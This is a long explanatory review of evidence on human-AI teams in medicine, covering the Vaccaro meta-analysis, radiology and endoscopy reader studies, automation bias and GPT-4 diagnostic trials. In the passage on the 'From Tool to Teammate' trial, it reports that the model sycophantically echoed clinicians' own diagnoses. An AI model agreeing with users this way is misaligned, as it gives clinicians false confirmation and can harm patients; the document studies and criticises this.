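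### How both results can be true

On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the teams did worse on average than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

One of the included experiments, by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, shows both effects. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, and people who saw its answer before deciding were right 69% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they still did four points worse than the AI alone because their overrides created more mistakes than they fixed.

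When Vaccaro and colleagues compared the teams with AI alone in every experiment, including those where the AI was the weaker partner, the teams came out slightly ahead at 0.30, though the interval of −0.03 to 0.62 includes no difference. The −0.23 means that using only the better partner for each task would have beaten the teams, but a hospital often doesn't know which partner is better until it has tested both. Comparing teams with the better partner also makes the teams look slightly worse than they were, because when the two partners were nearly equal, chance helped determine which one counted as better.

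### Who was stronger to begin with

The table gives the average g for the main groups of experiments.

| Experiments | Results pooled | Team against the better partner | Team against people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

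When people alone did better than the AI alone, comparing the team with the better partner is the same as comparing it with the person. The small difference between 0.46 and 0.40 comes from the statistical model. A separate analysis of those 121 results gives 0.39 for both comparisons.

On average, then, teams did better than either partner alone when people were stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The seven clinical datasets of Campagner and colleagues fit this pattern. The overall average of −0.23 also depends on which experiments researchers chose to run, because the AI was stronger in two-thirds of the results. With an even split, the same two subgroup averages would give roughly −0.04.

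Cabrera and colleagues also ran their experiment with photographs of birds, using the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same 73% accuracy. This time people alone got 81% right, and people with the AI got 90%, better than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but the experiments they pooled didn't test this directly.

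Part of the difference is arithmetic. If errors were independent, people judging reviews had to be 2.2 times as likely to override the AI when it was wrong as when it was right to match the AI's accuracy. People judging birds had an easier task, because to match their own unaided accuracy they had to be only 1.6 times as likely to switch to the AI's answer when only the AI was right as when only they were right. They did far better than that, so their judgement about when to switch must also have been good.

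### Creating, deciding and dividing the work

Decision tasks ask people to choose from a set of options or give a number, while creation tasks ask them to produce something open-ended, such as a text or a picture. Teams showed a loss on decision tasks and seemed to show a gain on creation tasks. The estimated gain was 0.19, with an interval of −0.09 to 0.48, so the true effect could easily be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation goes better because a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts.

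A diagnosis is a decision task, while a clinic note or a regulator's written assessment is closer to a creation task. But having a model write the first draft does not always produce synergy. In one of the included experiments, people edited AI-written summaries of online posts. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7 for quality, compared with 4.7 for the AI's unedited summaries and 5.8 for summaries people wrote without the AI.

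That was one of only three experiments that divided the work in advance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person looked at the AI's output and then made the final decision. The other two experiments with divided work both produced synergy:

- Physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of each patient and corrected it, and the AI then made the final assessment. This was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone.
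- A deferral rule divided a set of images between an AI and people. It scored 84%, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI.

The three experiments average g = 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is far too wide to support any conclusion. They still suggest that the poor overall average reflects one common arrangement more than every way of combining people and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to study divided work more and to spend less effort on explanations and confidence scores, neither of which made a significant difference on average.

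### How far the averages apply

An average of −0.23 is a poor guide to what will happen in any particular hospital, because chance explains little of the variation between studies. The share it can't explain, called I², was 97.7% for synergy and 93.8% for augmentation.

Synergy was common in these experiments, even though the average effect was negative. Vaccaro and colleagues report the variance of the effects, which I² doesn't measure. For synergy it is 1.19, which implies that true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average. If they follow a bell curve, about four in ten are above zero. Similarly, the team did better than either partner alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 results from decision tasks scored by accuracy.

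Another reason for caution is that 164 of the 370 results came from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Unlike a radiologist with years of training, someone who has never studied fake reviews has little basis for overruling an AI. Compared with the better of the human or AI working alone, teams with crowdworkers did somewhat worse (−0.29) than other teams (−0.14), but the difference was not significant.

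The pooled experiments also used older AI. The search ended in June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release, so almost none of the experiments could have used a model of that class. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) warn that the systems were often simple classifiers and that the results may not apply to work with current models. They still conclude that organisations shouldn't add a human reviewer to a stronger system just to look compliant.

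Although teams did worst when the AI was stronger than the person, synergy was higher in newer studies and with more advanced models. Average synergy rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023, and it was about zero for deep learning, compared with −0.59 for simpler models. Researchers may have become better at designing teams, or they may have used deep learning more for tasks people are also good at, such as recognising images. Neither trend shows what happens when the AI is far better than the person.

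The true gain from augmentation, compared with people working alone, is probably smaller than 0.64. Small studies reported larger gains than big studies did, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern for augmentation but not for synergy, and they didn't correct for it because correction methods can overshoot.

### What the referees objected to

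The referees' reports and replies in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* show that the first version of Vaccaro and colleagues' paper reviewed only 25 papers and included new experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, an early large language model. One referee found the scope too limited, and another advised dropping the experiments and expanding the review. Vaccaro and colleagues did both, which gave them a far larger sample but removed their own test of a language model.

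A third referee questioned the whole approach. The referee argued that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they fear rare, disastrous errors, rather than to raise average accuracy, and that an average can't show whether people prevent those errors. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that this mattered and added a passage recommending measures that weight each error by its severity. They also argued that augmentation is a suitable measure in such high-stakes settings.

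This reply is more a concession than an answer. A team could score slightly below the AI on average and still be the better choice if the person catches the few mistakes that would kill someone. But the referee gave no evidence that people catch them, and a person who overrides correct answers can also cause a disaster. To settle this, experiments would need to count severe errors separately and include enough cases for them to occur.

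Another referee objected to using the term "weak synergy" for a benefit to the person, because it would also cover Google and PowerPoint. Vaccaro and colleagues changed the term to "human augmentation". The same referee wrote that the search for teams that outperform both the person and the AI "keeps banging its head against a wall", and strongly recommended publication.

### Formulas, models and clinicians compared separately

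The result depends heavily on who is stronger, and clinicians have seldom clearly outperformed formulas. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 studies in medicine, psychology and related fields. It compared experts' judgements with the predictions of formulas and other fixed rules, as Meehl had done in 1954. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, with the rest roughly equal.

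Experience didn't remove the formulas' advantage. Clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview, contrary to the expectation that personal contact with the patient helps the expert. But Grove and colleagues compared clinicians only with formulas, not with teams. Their results make it likely that many prediction tasks belong in the row of the table where the AI alone outperforms the human alone. Teams did worst against the better partner on those tasks.

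*Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that clinicians were generally more accurate than early language models, though results varied substantially between studies (I² = 77%). *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI* covered 83 studies published up to June 2024 and found that generative AI got only 52.1% of diagnoses right. These figures are too old to show whether clinicians or AI models are more accurate now.

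### Clinicians using language models

The newer meta-analyses find that language models help clinicians slightly. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. Physicians who used a model were more accurate than those who didn't (g = 0.20, interval 0.12 to 0.29). The models included GPT-4, Google's diagnostic system AMIE and the medical model MedFound-DX-PA.

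An update extends the search to June 2026 and nearly triples the number of studies. According to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), it covers 42 studies and 101 results and puts the benefit at 0.22, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.27. At that size, the average physician with a model would do better than about 59% of physicians without one. Yesil Science doesn't give I² but says the benefits varied widely between specialties and models. The narrow interval means that the average is estimated precisely, but the benefit from one model in one clinic could be quite different. Most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings.

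The difference between 0.22 and the 0.64 reported by Vaccaro and colleagues does not show that language models help less than older AI. Physicians probably have less room to improve than crowdworkers, publication bias probably inflates the 0.64, and g also depends on how much scores vary within each study. Both versions of the newer analysis compare physicians only with other physicians, so the 0.22 is evidence of augmentation but has no bearing on synergy.

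Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, looked at studies that also tested the model alone, and found that clinicians with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone. In one such trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 82% to 85% with a model and 75% without one, while the model alone scored 90%. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise that review and another from 2026 on diagnosis and triage. Both reviews found that clinicians with a model did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures, but they also found large variation and substantial risks of bias.

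Clinical studies of AI in general show much the same result. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 studies, finds that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams rarely do better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, as expected if the weaker partner has more to gain. Clinicians also benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they had to answer before seeing the output. This fits the datasets of Campagner and colleagues, in which clinicians who answered first were reluctant to change their answers. However, the 52 studies differed in many other ways, so the order of work may not be the cause.

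There is even less evidence so far that using models saves time, a claim Pitts and Califf make for drug reviewers. Wang and colleagues could pool only three studies of clinicians on this question. On average, using a model added 0.4 minutes, with an interval from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost. The quality of clinicians' documentation improved, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%, and finding those errors before signing also takes time.

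## Experiments with clinicians reading images

Specialists who read medical images are a fairer test of augmented intelligence than the crowdworkers in many of the pooled experiments. These specialists have often gained little from AI advice. They followed some incorrect advice and ignored the AI in many cases where it was right.

### How a reader study works

In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of images with and without AI, and researchers score the answers against a reference standard. Often each clinician reads the same images both ways, so that differences in skill between clinicians aren't mistaken for an effect of the AI. The two readings are several weeks apart so that the clinician's memory of the first one fades.

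In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 screening mammograms with and without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. With AI, they detected cancer more accurately and looked more at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported their sensitivity as comparable (81.7% without AI and 87.2% with it) and their reading time as about 30 seconds either way.

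Half of those mammograms showed cancer, according to Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening*. In a large Swedish screening trial, ordinary reading found cancer in five of every 1,000 women (trial report, cited in Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). At that rate, 150 typical mammograms would probably include one cancer or none, so researchers have to add more cancers. But radiologists who expect cancer in every second image may look harder and recall women more readily than they do at work. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) set out to study this effect in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, also using equal numbers of women with and without cancer.

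Researchers often add extra AI mistakes too, for the same reason. This exaggerates the total damage from bad advice but could understate the damage from each mistake, because a radiologist who rarely catches the AI making a mistake may stop checking.

Reader studies also leave out the time pressure of clinical work and the harm a wrong answer can do to a patient. The largest experiment of this kind offers some reassurance about the lack of consequences. Some of the radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference, and the participants were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients.

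### The chest X-ray experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report that experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, and first circulated the results in 2023. They recruited 227 radiologists, most through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and gave them chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford.

The AI was CheXpert, an academic model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It takes only the image as input and gives a probability for each possible finding. At work, radiologists also have a clinical history, which here meant the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can change what a shadow on the lung means. If the patient has a persistent cough, the shadow is probably pus from pneumonia. Without a persistent cough, it is more likely to be blood, which makes cancer more likely.

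Agarwal and colleagues varied the AI and the history separately, so a radiologist saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the history, or with both. They did this in three ways, because each has a weakness:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each condition, and never saw a patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart.
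- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then the same 50 with it.

Before starting, all participants saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and had to answer questions about how the AI worked. For each finding, they then estimated the probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital, who had the image and the patient's history. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with this panel, which had the history that the AI lacked.

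The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a hazy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the central chest. The AI scored 0.85 on a standard measure of how well a reader separates patients with a finding from those without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored better than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the AI's probability with a radiologist's own gave a score of 0.88, so using both could improve results.

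The AI's advice moved the radiologists' probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average it brought them no closer to the panel's verdict, and it made them about 4% slower. The clinical history reduced their average distance from the panel's verdict by 4%. This gain is small, but it shows that radiologists know useful things the model doesn't. Part of this advantage would disappear if developers could train a model on histories as well as images, which privacy rules currently make difficult.

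Experiments with digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, give a similar average result. The 2026 meta-analysis *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* reports no significant improvement with AI on any measure, for junior or senior radiologists.

### Two mistakes in using the advice

In the chest X-ray experiment, the average effect of AI advice was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Advice helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent or when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when the AI was unsure or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was there.

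A radiologist who used the advice perfectly would never lose from it on average, because worthless advice can be ignored. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model to the readings in which the same radiologist had judged the same patient with and without AI:

log(odds with AI) = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The weights b, on the AI's evidence, and d, on the user's own, are both 1 for a perfect user who counts only what the AI's evidence adds to what they already know. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists under-relied on the AI by giving its evidence far less weight than their own.

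Giving the AI's evidence too little weight can't by itself explain the harm, because a radiologist who does this still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. In the best-fitting version, radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Amin and colleagues later built their theory around this double counting.

Suppose 15% of patients have an opacity. A radiologist studies a faint shadow, judges it probably harmless, and puts the chance of an opacity at 10%. The AI puts it at 30% because of the same shadow. Since 30% is above the 15% average, it looks like new evidence of disease, and with the weights above the radiologist raises the estimate to about 15%. The estimate should have stayed at 10%, because the radiologist had already taken the shadow into account.

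The data fit this account well. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, whereas a perfect user would have lowered them. In about a quarter of assessments, the model predicted that advice would help despite the double counting, and the advice brought radiologists 9.5 percentage points closer to the panel. In another 22.5%, it predicted that double counting would push them the wrong way, and they ended up 4.2 points further from the panel. In the remaining half, where the prediction was ambiguous, they ended up 3.2 points further away. The average effect across all assessments was almost zero.

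Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of lawsuits makes radiologists revise their estimates only upwards. It can't be the whole explanation, because they revised downwards when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. However, the researchers did not observe the radiologists' reasoning directly or preregister this part of the analysis. The finding that uncertain advice made radiologists worse doesn't depend on the model and is more secure.

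### Sending each case to one reader

If radiologists can't combine their own opinion with the AI's well, a hospital might do better to ask for only one. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether each case was best read by the radiologist alone, the AI alone or the radiologist with AI. This is deferral with a third option, in which the radiologist and the AI work together. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. They estimated from the radiologists' follow-up decisions that a false alarm typically counts half as much as a missed finding.

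For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more of the cases, up to about 51%. In most of those cases, they should work without seeing the AI's answer.

AI advice helps mostly in cases that don't need a radiologist. When the AI is confident that an opacity is absent, its advice improves the radiologist's answer, but the AI alone does even better, without taking up a radiologist's time. When the AI is unsure, radiologists do better than it does, and by a wider margin if they haven't seen its estimate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

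This conclusion would change if radiologists learned to use the AI's advice properly. The same calculation assigns many more cases to the radiologist with AI if it assumes the radiologist uses the advice perfectly. The participants had brief training and little time to learn from their mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether months of feedback would be enough to teach them this.

The calculation also treats one finding at a time. A radiologist's report covers the whole X-ray, so if the AI can safely decide about the lungs but not the heart, the hospital still has to pay a radiologist to read it. Like the simulation of CoDoC, the calculation assumes that radiologists wouldn't change how they read once the AI was handling the easy cases.

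### Which radiologists gain

About 48% of the radiologists did better with AI on the two main findings. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to predict who would gain, studying 140 of the radiologists across all 15 findings for which the AI gave a probability. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI before did not predict who gained. Neither did unaided skill, although weaker readers have more room to improve. The AI's errors mattered much more, as radiologists gained less where its predictions were further from the truth.

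The result on skill depends on measuring skill and improvement on different patients. A radiologist who has an unlucky day without AI will look unskilled and will probably do better next time, with or without help. If researchers use the same readings to measure both skill and improvement, the AI will seem to help weak readers most. When Yu and colleagues did this deliberately, they found a strong relationship between skill and improvement. When they used separate sets of patients, the relationship was no longer significant.

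*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) partly revises their conclusion. It uses all 227 radiologists and adds a second trait, how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their average accuracy. A radiologist who is 90% confident on average and right 90% of the time does well on this measure. Less accurate radiologists gained more from AI than others who judged their own accuracy equally well, and radiologists who judged their accuracy better gained more than others who were equally accurate.

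This makes sense, since people who know how often they are wrong should be better at deciding when to take advice. But the differences are small. Average accuracy across the 15 findings rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI, and a typical difference in either trait was associated with an extra gain of 0.5 to 0.7 points. The pattern was also not statistically significant in some of Martin's checks, including one restricted to 140 of the radiologists. So far, hospitals have little reason to give AI only to junior staff or only to weaker readers.

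### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, gives the clearest estimate of automation bias among radiologists. In the experiment, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

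| Radiologists | Number | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The numbers in each group come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience helped, but when the advice was wrong, even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, misread over half of the mammograms. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow advice that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

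The table compares readings made with right and wrong advice, and nobody read the mammograms without advice. Some of the gap is therefore the benefit of good advice, and the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes radiologists would have made anyway. They also got about a fifth of the mammograms wrong when the advice was right, so they were ignoring good suggestions as well as following bad ones. If the rates in the table held across all 40 test images, the inexperienced group would have scored about 62% and the very experienced group about 71%, compared with 70% for copying every suggestion.

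Sánchez argues that these figures don't apply to clinical practice, because the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than products in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences. Sánchez seems right about the size of the effect. A real AI also makes different mistakes from those a researcher would invent, and some of them may be easier to spot.

More recent experiments have compared readers with and without AI on cases that the AI gets wrong. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women it had falsely flagged.

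AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, in results published in July 2026, readers working alone found 71% of the cancers the AI missed, but only 39% when they used the AI. This is better evidence of automation bias than the 2023 experiment, because the AI was real and the same people had read the same images without it. Their eye movements on these cases barely changed, with 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. The AI may therefore have affected how they interpreted the images more than how hard they looked.

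The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of the healthy women it had wrongly marked when working alone, and 39% with the AI. The AI displayed every mark that scored at least 10 out of 100, along with the score, and low scores may have reassured readers even though the marks were wrong. In one healthy woman, it marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six without the AI to two with it.

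False alarms can be a bigger problem for less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI and seven with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

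These are small studies, but they suggest that experience protects people better against a false mark than against a missing one. An expert can look at a marked spot and see that the artery is normal, but has no particular spot to check when the AI marks nothing. The very experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment may have done badly because they received a category for the whole image, which is harder to check than a mark.

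### Ignoring right advice

Endoscopists in a 2025 study made the opposite mistake more often. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 endoscopists looking for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes and can become cancerous. They watched videos of examinations with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious tissue, and biopsies supplied the reference standard. The published counts cover 1,034 pairs of decisions:

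| AI's advice | Endoscopist without AI | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 629 | 11 |
| right | wrong | 86 | 154 |
| wrong | right | 50 | 20 |
| wrong | wrong | 5 | 79 |

By these counts, the endoscopists were right 69% of the time alone and 74% with AI, while the AI alone was right 85% of the time. The AI improved their accuracy (augmentation), but there was no synergy, because they were still less accurate with AI than the AI was alone. In 165 cases (16%), the endoscopists gave a wrong answer with AI although the AI's answer was right, and in 154 of these they had also been wrong without AI.

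The endoscopists were also poor at telling good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer 36% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and 29% of the time when it was wrong and they had been right. In the earlier notation for overrides, h was 0.71 and k was 0.64. To match the AI alone, h would have had to be about 3.4 times k.

Roser and colleagues estimate that "blind trust" in the AI would have produced about 16% more correct assessments, but this counts the 165 cases the endoscopists would have gained and leaves out the 55 in which they were right and the AI was wrong. The net gain would have been 110 cases, or about 11%. Of the 710 diagnoses that were correct without AI, 31 (about 4%) became incorrect. The abstract puts this share at 9%, but that figure is 11 of the 122 changes of mind, and all 11 went against correct advice.

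In later interviews, endoscopists often couldn't say why they had ignored the AI, except that its suggestion "did not feel right". Steady highlighting was a useful clue, accounting for 82% of the changes from wrong to right but only 37.5% of the changes from right to wrong. Confidence was a worse guide, since it rose with AI and fell when the researchers took the AI away, even though accuracy didn't fall.

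Differences in experimental design probably explain part of why radiologists followed bad advice so readily while endoscopists resisted good advice. In the 2023 mammogram experiment, readers saw the AI's suggestion before giving any answer, and they had just learned to trust the AI from ten correct suggestions. Many of the endoscopists' decisions came after they had judged the same video alone. Judging cases alone first may also have made clinicians stubborn in the datasets of Campagner and colleagues. In the chest X-ray experiment, the same readers gave the AI too little weight overall and still let it mislead them when its predictions were uncertain.

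How much clinicians rely on an AI can also change as they get used to it, which a study lasting a few sessions will miss. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reports that radiologists in routine hospital use at first rejected 30% of the lung clots an AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year.

### Whether explanations help

The usual proposal for fixing both mistakes is to show clinicians an explanation of the AI's answer, so that they can follow the answer when the explanation is sound and overrule it when it isn't. For images, this is most often a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found that 37 studies, or 72.5% of those it covered, used heatmaps or similar methods.

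Clinicians generally say heatmaps are understandable and trustworthy, but the more rigorous studies in the review found that they had little effect on accuracy. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap, so nearly all of the gain came from the prediction. When the heatmap changed a neurosurgeon's mind, the change was wrong 31% of the time. The invented AI in the 2023 mammogram experiment also displayed a heatmap, and readers still followed its mistakes.

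A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the AI's prediction, but not why. If it highlights a real lump, the radiologist still has to decide whether the lump is cancer. Sánchez adds that such explanations are approximations made after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A convincing explanation could make clinicians trust the AI more without helping them see when it is wrong.

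Language models can explain their answers in words, which at least gives clinicians reasoning to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists and 20 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answers in one of three formats. The last column of the table shows how often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

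| Format | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order, each with a brief reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

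The ranked list did worst, although it resembles the way doctors normally reason about a difficult case. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options seems complete, so radiologists stop looking for a sixth. They think the step-by-step format helped radiologists see when the model was wrong.

The evidence for that second claim is weaker than the evidence for the main result. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model 30% of the time, whether they saw step-by-step reasoning or a diagnosis with hardly any explanation. The main difference is between the ranked list and the other two formats.

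GPT-4 was also right more often when asked to reason step by step, so that group received better advice as well as longer explanations. Step-by-step reasoning still had the advantage after a statistical adjustment for this. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 96% with the ranked list. This restriction excludes many of the cases in which the format could have mattered most. The difference between those two formats was also not significant after adjusting for the radiologists' experience and skills.

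The "same wrong diagnosis" figures also count radiologists who would have made the same mistake without AI as having followed the model. The model was wrong on different cases in each format, and on only four to seven of the 20. An experiment that gave every group the same diagnoses, right and wrong, and changed only the explanation would give a much clearer answer.

Even in the best format, the radiologists did worse than GPT-4 alone. They read one or two selected images with a description of about 55 words, so they could not search the patient's history, compare earlier scans or call a colleague. Radiologists would normally find the facts that justify overriding the model in these ways.

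## Experiments with language models on written cases

Language models do well on written medical cases, often better than physicians who are using the same model. Using a model has usually helped physicians somewhat, but in most experiments that compared them with the model alone, they would have scored higher by copying its answer.

### A disappointing trial in 2023

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment run at the end of 2023. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes (written patient cases). About half were attending physicians, and the rest were residents, who are still in training. Everyone could use Google and the usual medical reference sites, and a randomly chosen half could also use ChatGPT running GPT-4.

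For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each one, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. The graders didn't know who wrote each answer. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so Sánchez reads the trial as ruling out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

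GPT-4's score of 92%, 16 points above that of the physicians who could use it, is a share of the marks on a rubric, not the share of diagnoses it got right. Of the rubric's 19 points, 12 are for the evidence for and against three diagnoses, three for naming plausible diagnoses, two for next steps and two for the final diagnosis. A physician who recognised the disease at once and wrote little else would have got a poor mark. GPT-4 can complete every part of the answer in seconds, while the physicians spent about nine minutes on each case and typically finished five of the six. On the final diagnosis alone, the odds of being right were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, but the interval, from 0.7 to 2.8, is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

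### Why they gained so little

Goh and colleagues offered several explanations, but as Sánchez notes, the trial tested none of them. Inexperience is an obvious candidate, since only eight of the 50 physicians used ChatGPT every week and another eight had never tried it. Physicians who used it more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without, and the others gained nothing. But the interval for the regular users' gain was −7 to 16 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

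Poor prompts could also be a cause. The researchers refined their own prompt before testing GPT-4 alone, whereas the physicians got no instruction. A physician who has already settled on a diagnosis may also dismiss a different one suggested by the model, much as the endoscopists dismissed correct warnings about Barrett's oesophagus.

The trial in *From Tool to Teammate* tried to address both problems. It reused the six cases and the rubric, but its 70 clinicians worked with a customised GPT-4 and saw a demonstration of how to paste the whole case into it. One group of 43 answered first, then pasted in the case and their answers. The model was set up to produce its own answer, compare it with the clinician's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. The other 27 could see the model's answer before giving their own. Clinicians who answered first scored 82%, and those who could see the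 model's answer first scored 85%, compared with 75% using ordinary references.

Among the clinicians who answered first, scores on the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps rose by 15%, about twice the gain on the whole rubric, so the overall gain can't just come from filling in more boxes. Scores on those four points went up in 52 cases and down in 12.

The cause of the gain is less clear. These clinicians had more practice with AI than those in the earlier trial (39% used it weekly, compared with 16%). The 75% baseline also came from the first answers of clinicians who then revised them, and a second look at a case might help a little even without AI.

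The two opinions were also not independent. The model had instructions to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answer. But in a sample of 29 cases where the clinician had gone first, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matching cases where the model hadn't received a clinician's answer. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy, and it's a serious flaw in a second opinion. A physician who sees their own diagnoses in the model's list will probably treat them as new evidence, which is the double counting that misled radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment. An easy remedy may be for the software to run the model on the case before giving it the clinician's answer.

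### Treatment decisions and training

Ordinary ChatGPT did help physicians with questions about patient management. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage five patients, where there is often no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored six to seven points higher than those with only conventional resources. A gain of that size also lies within the confidence interval from the diagnosis trial, so the two results are compatible and don't show that GPT-4 helps with management but not with diagnosis.

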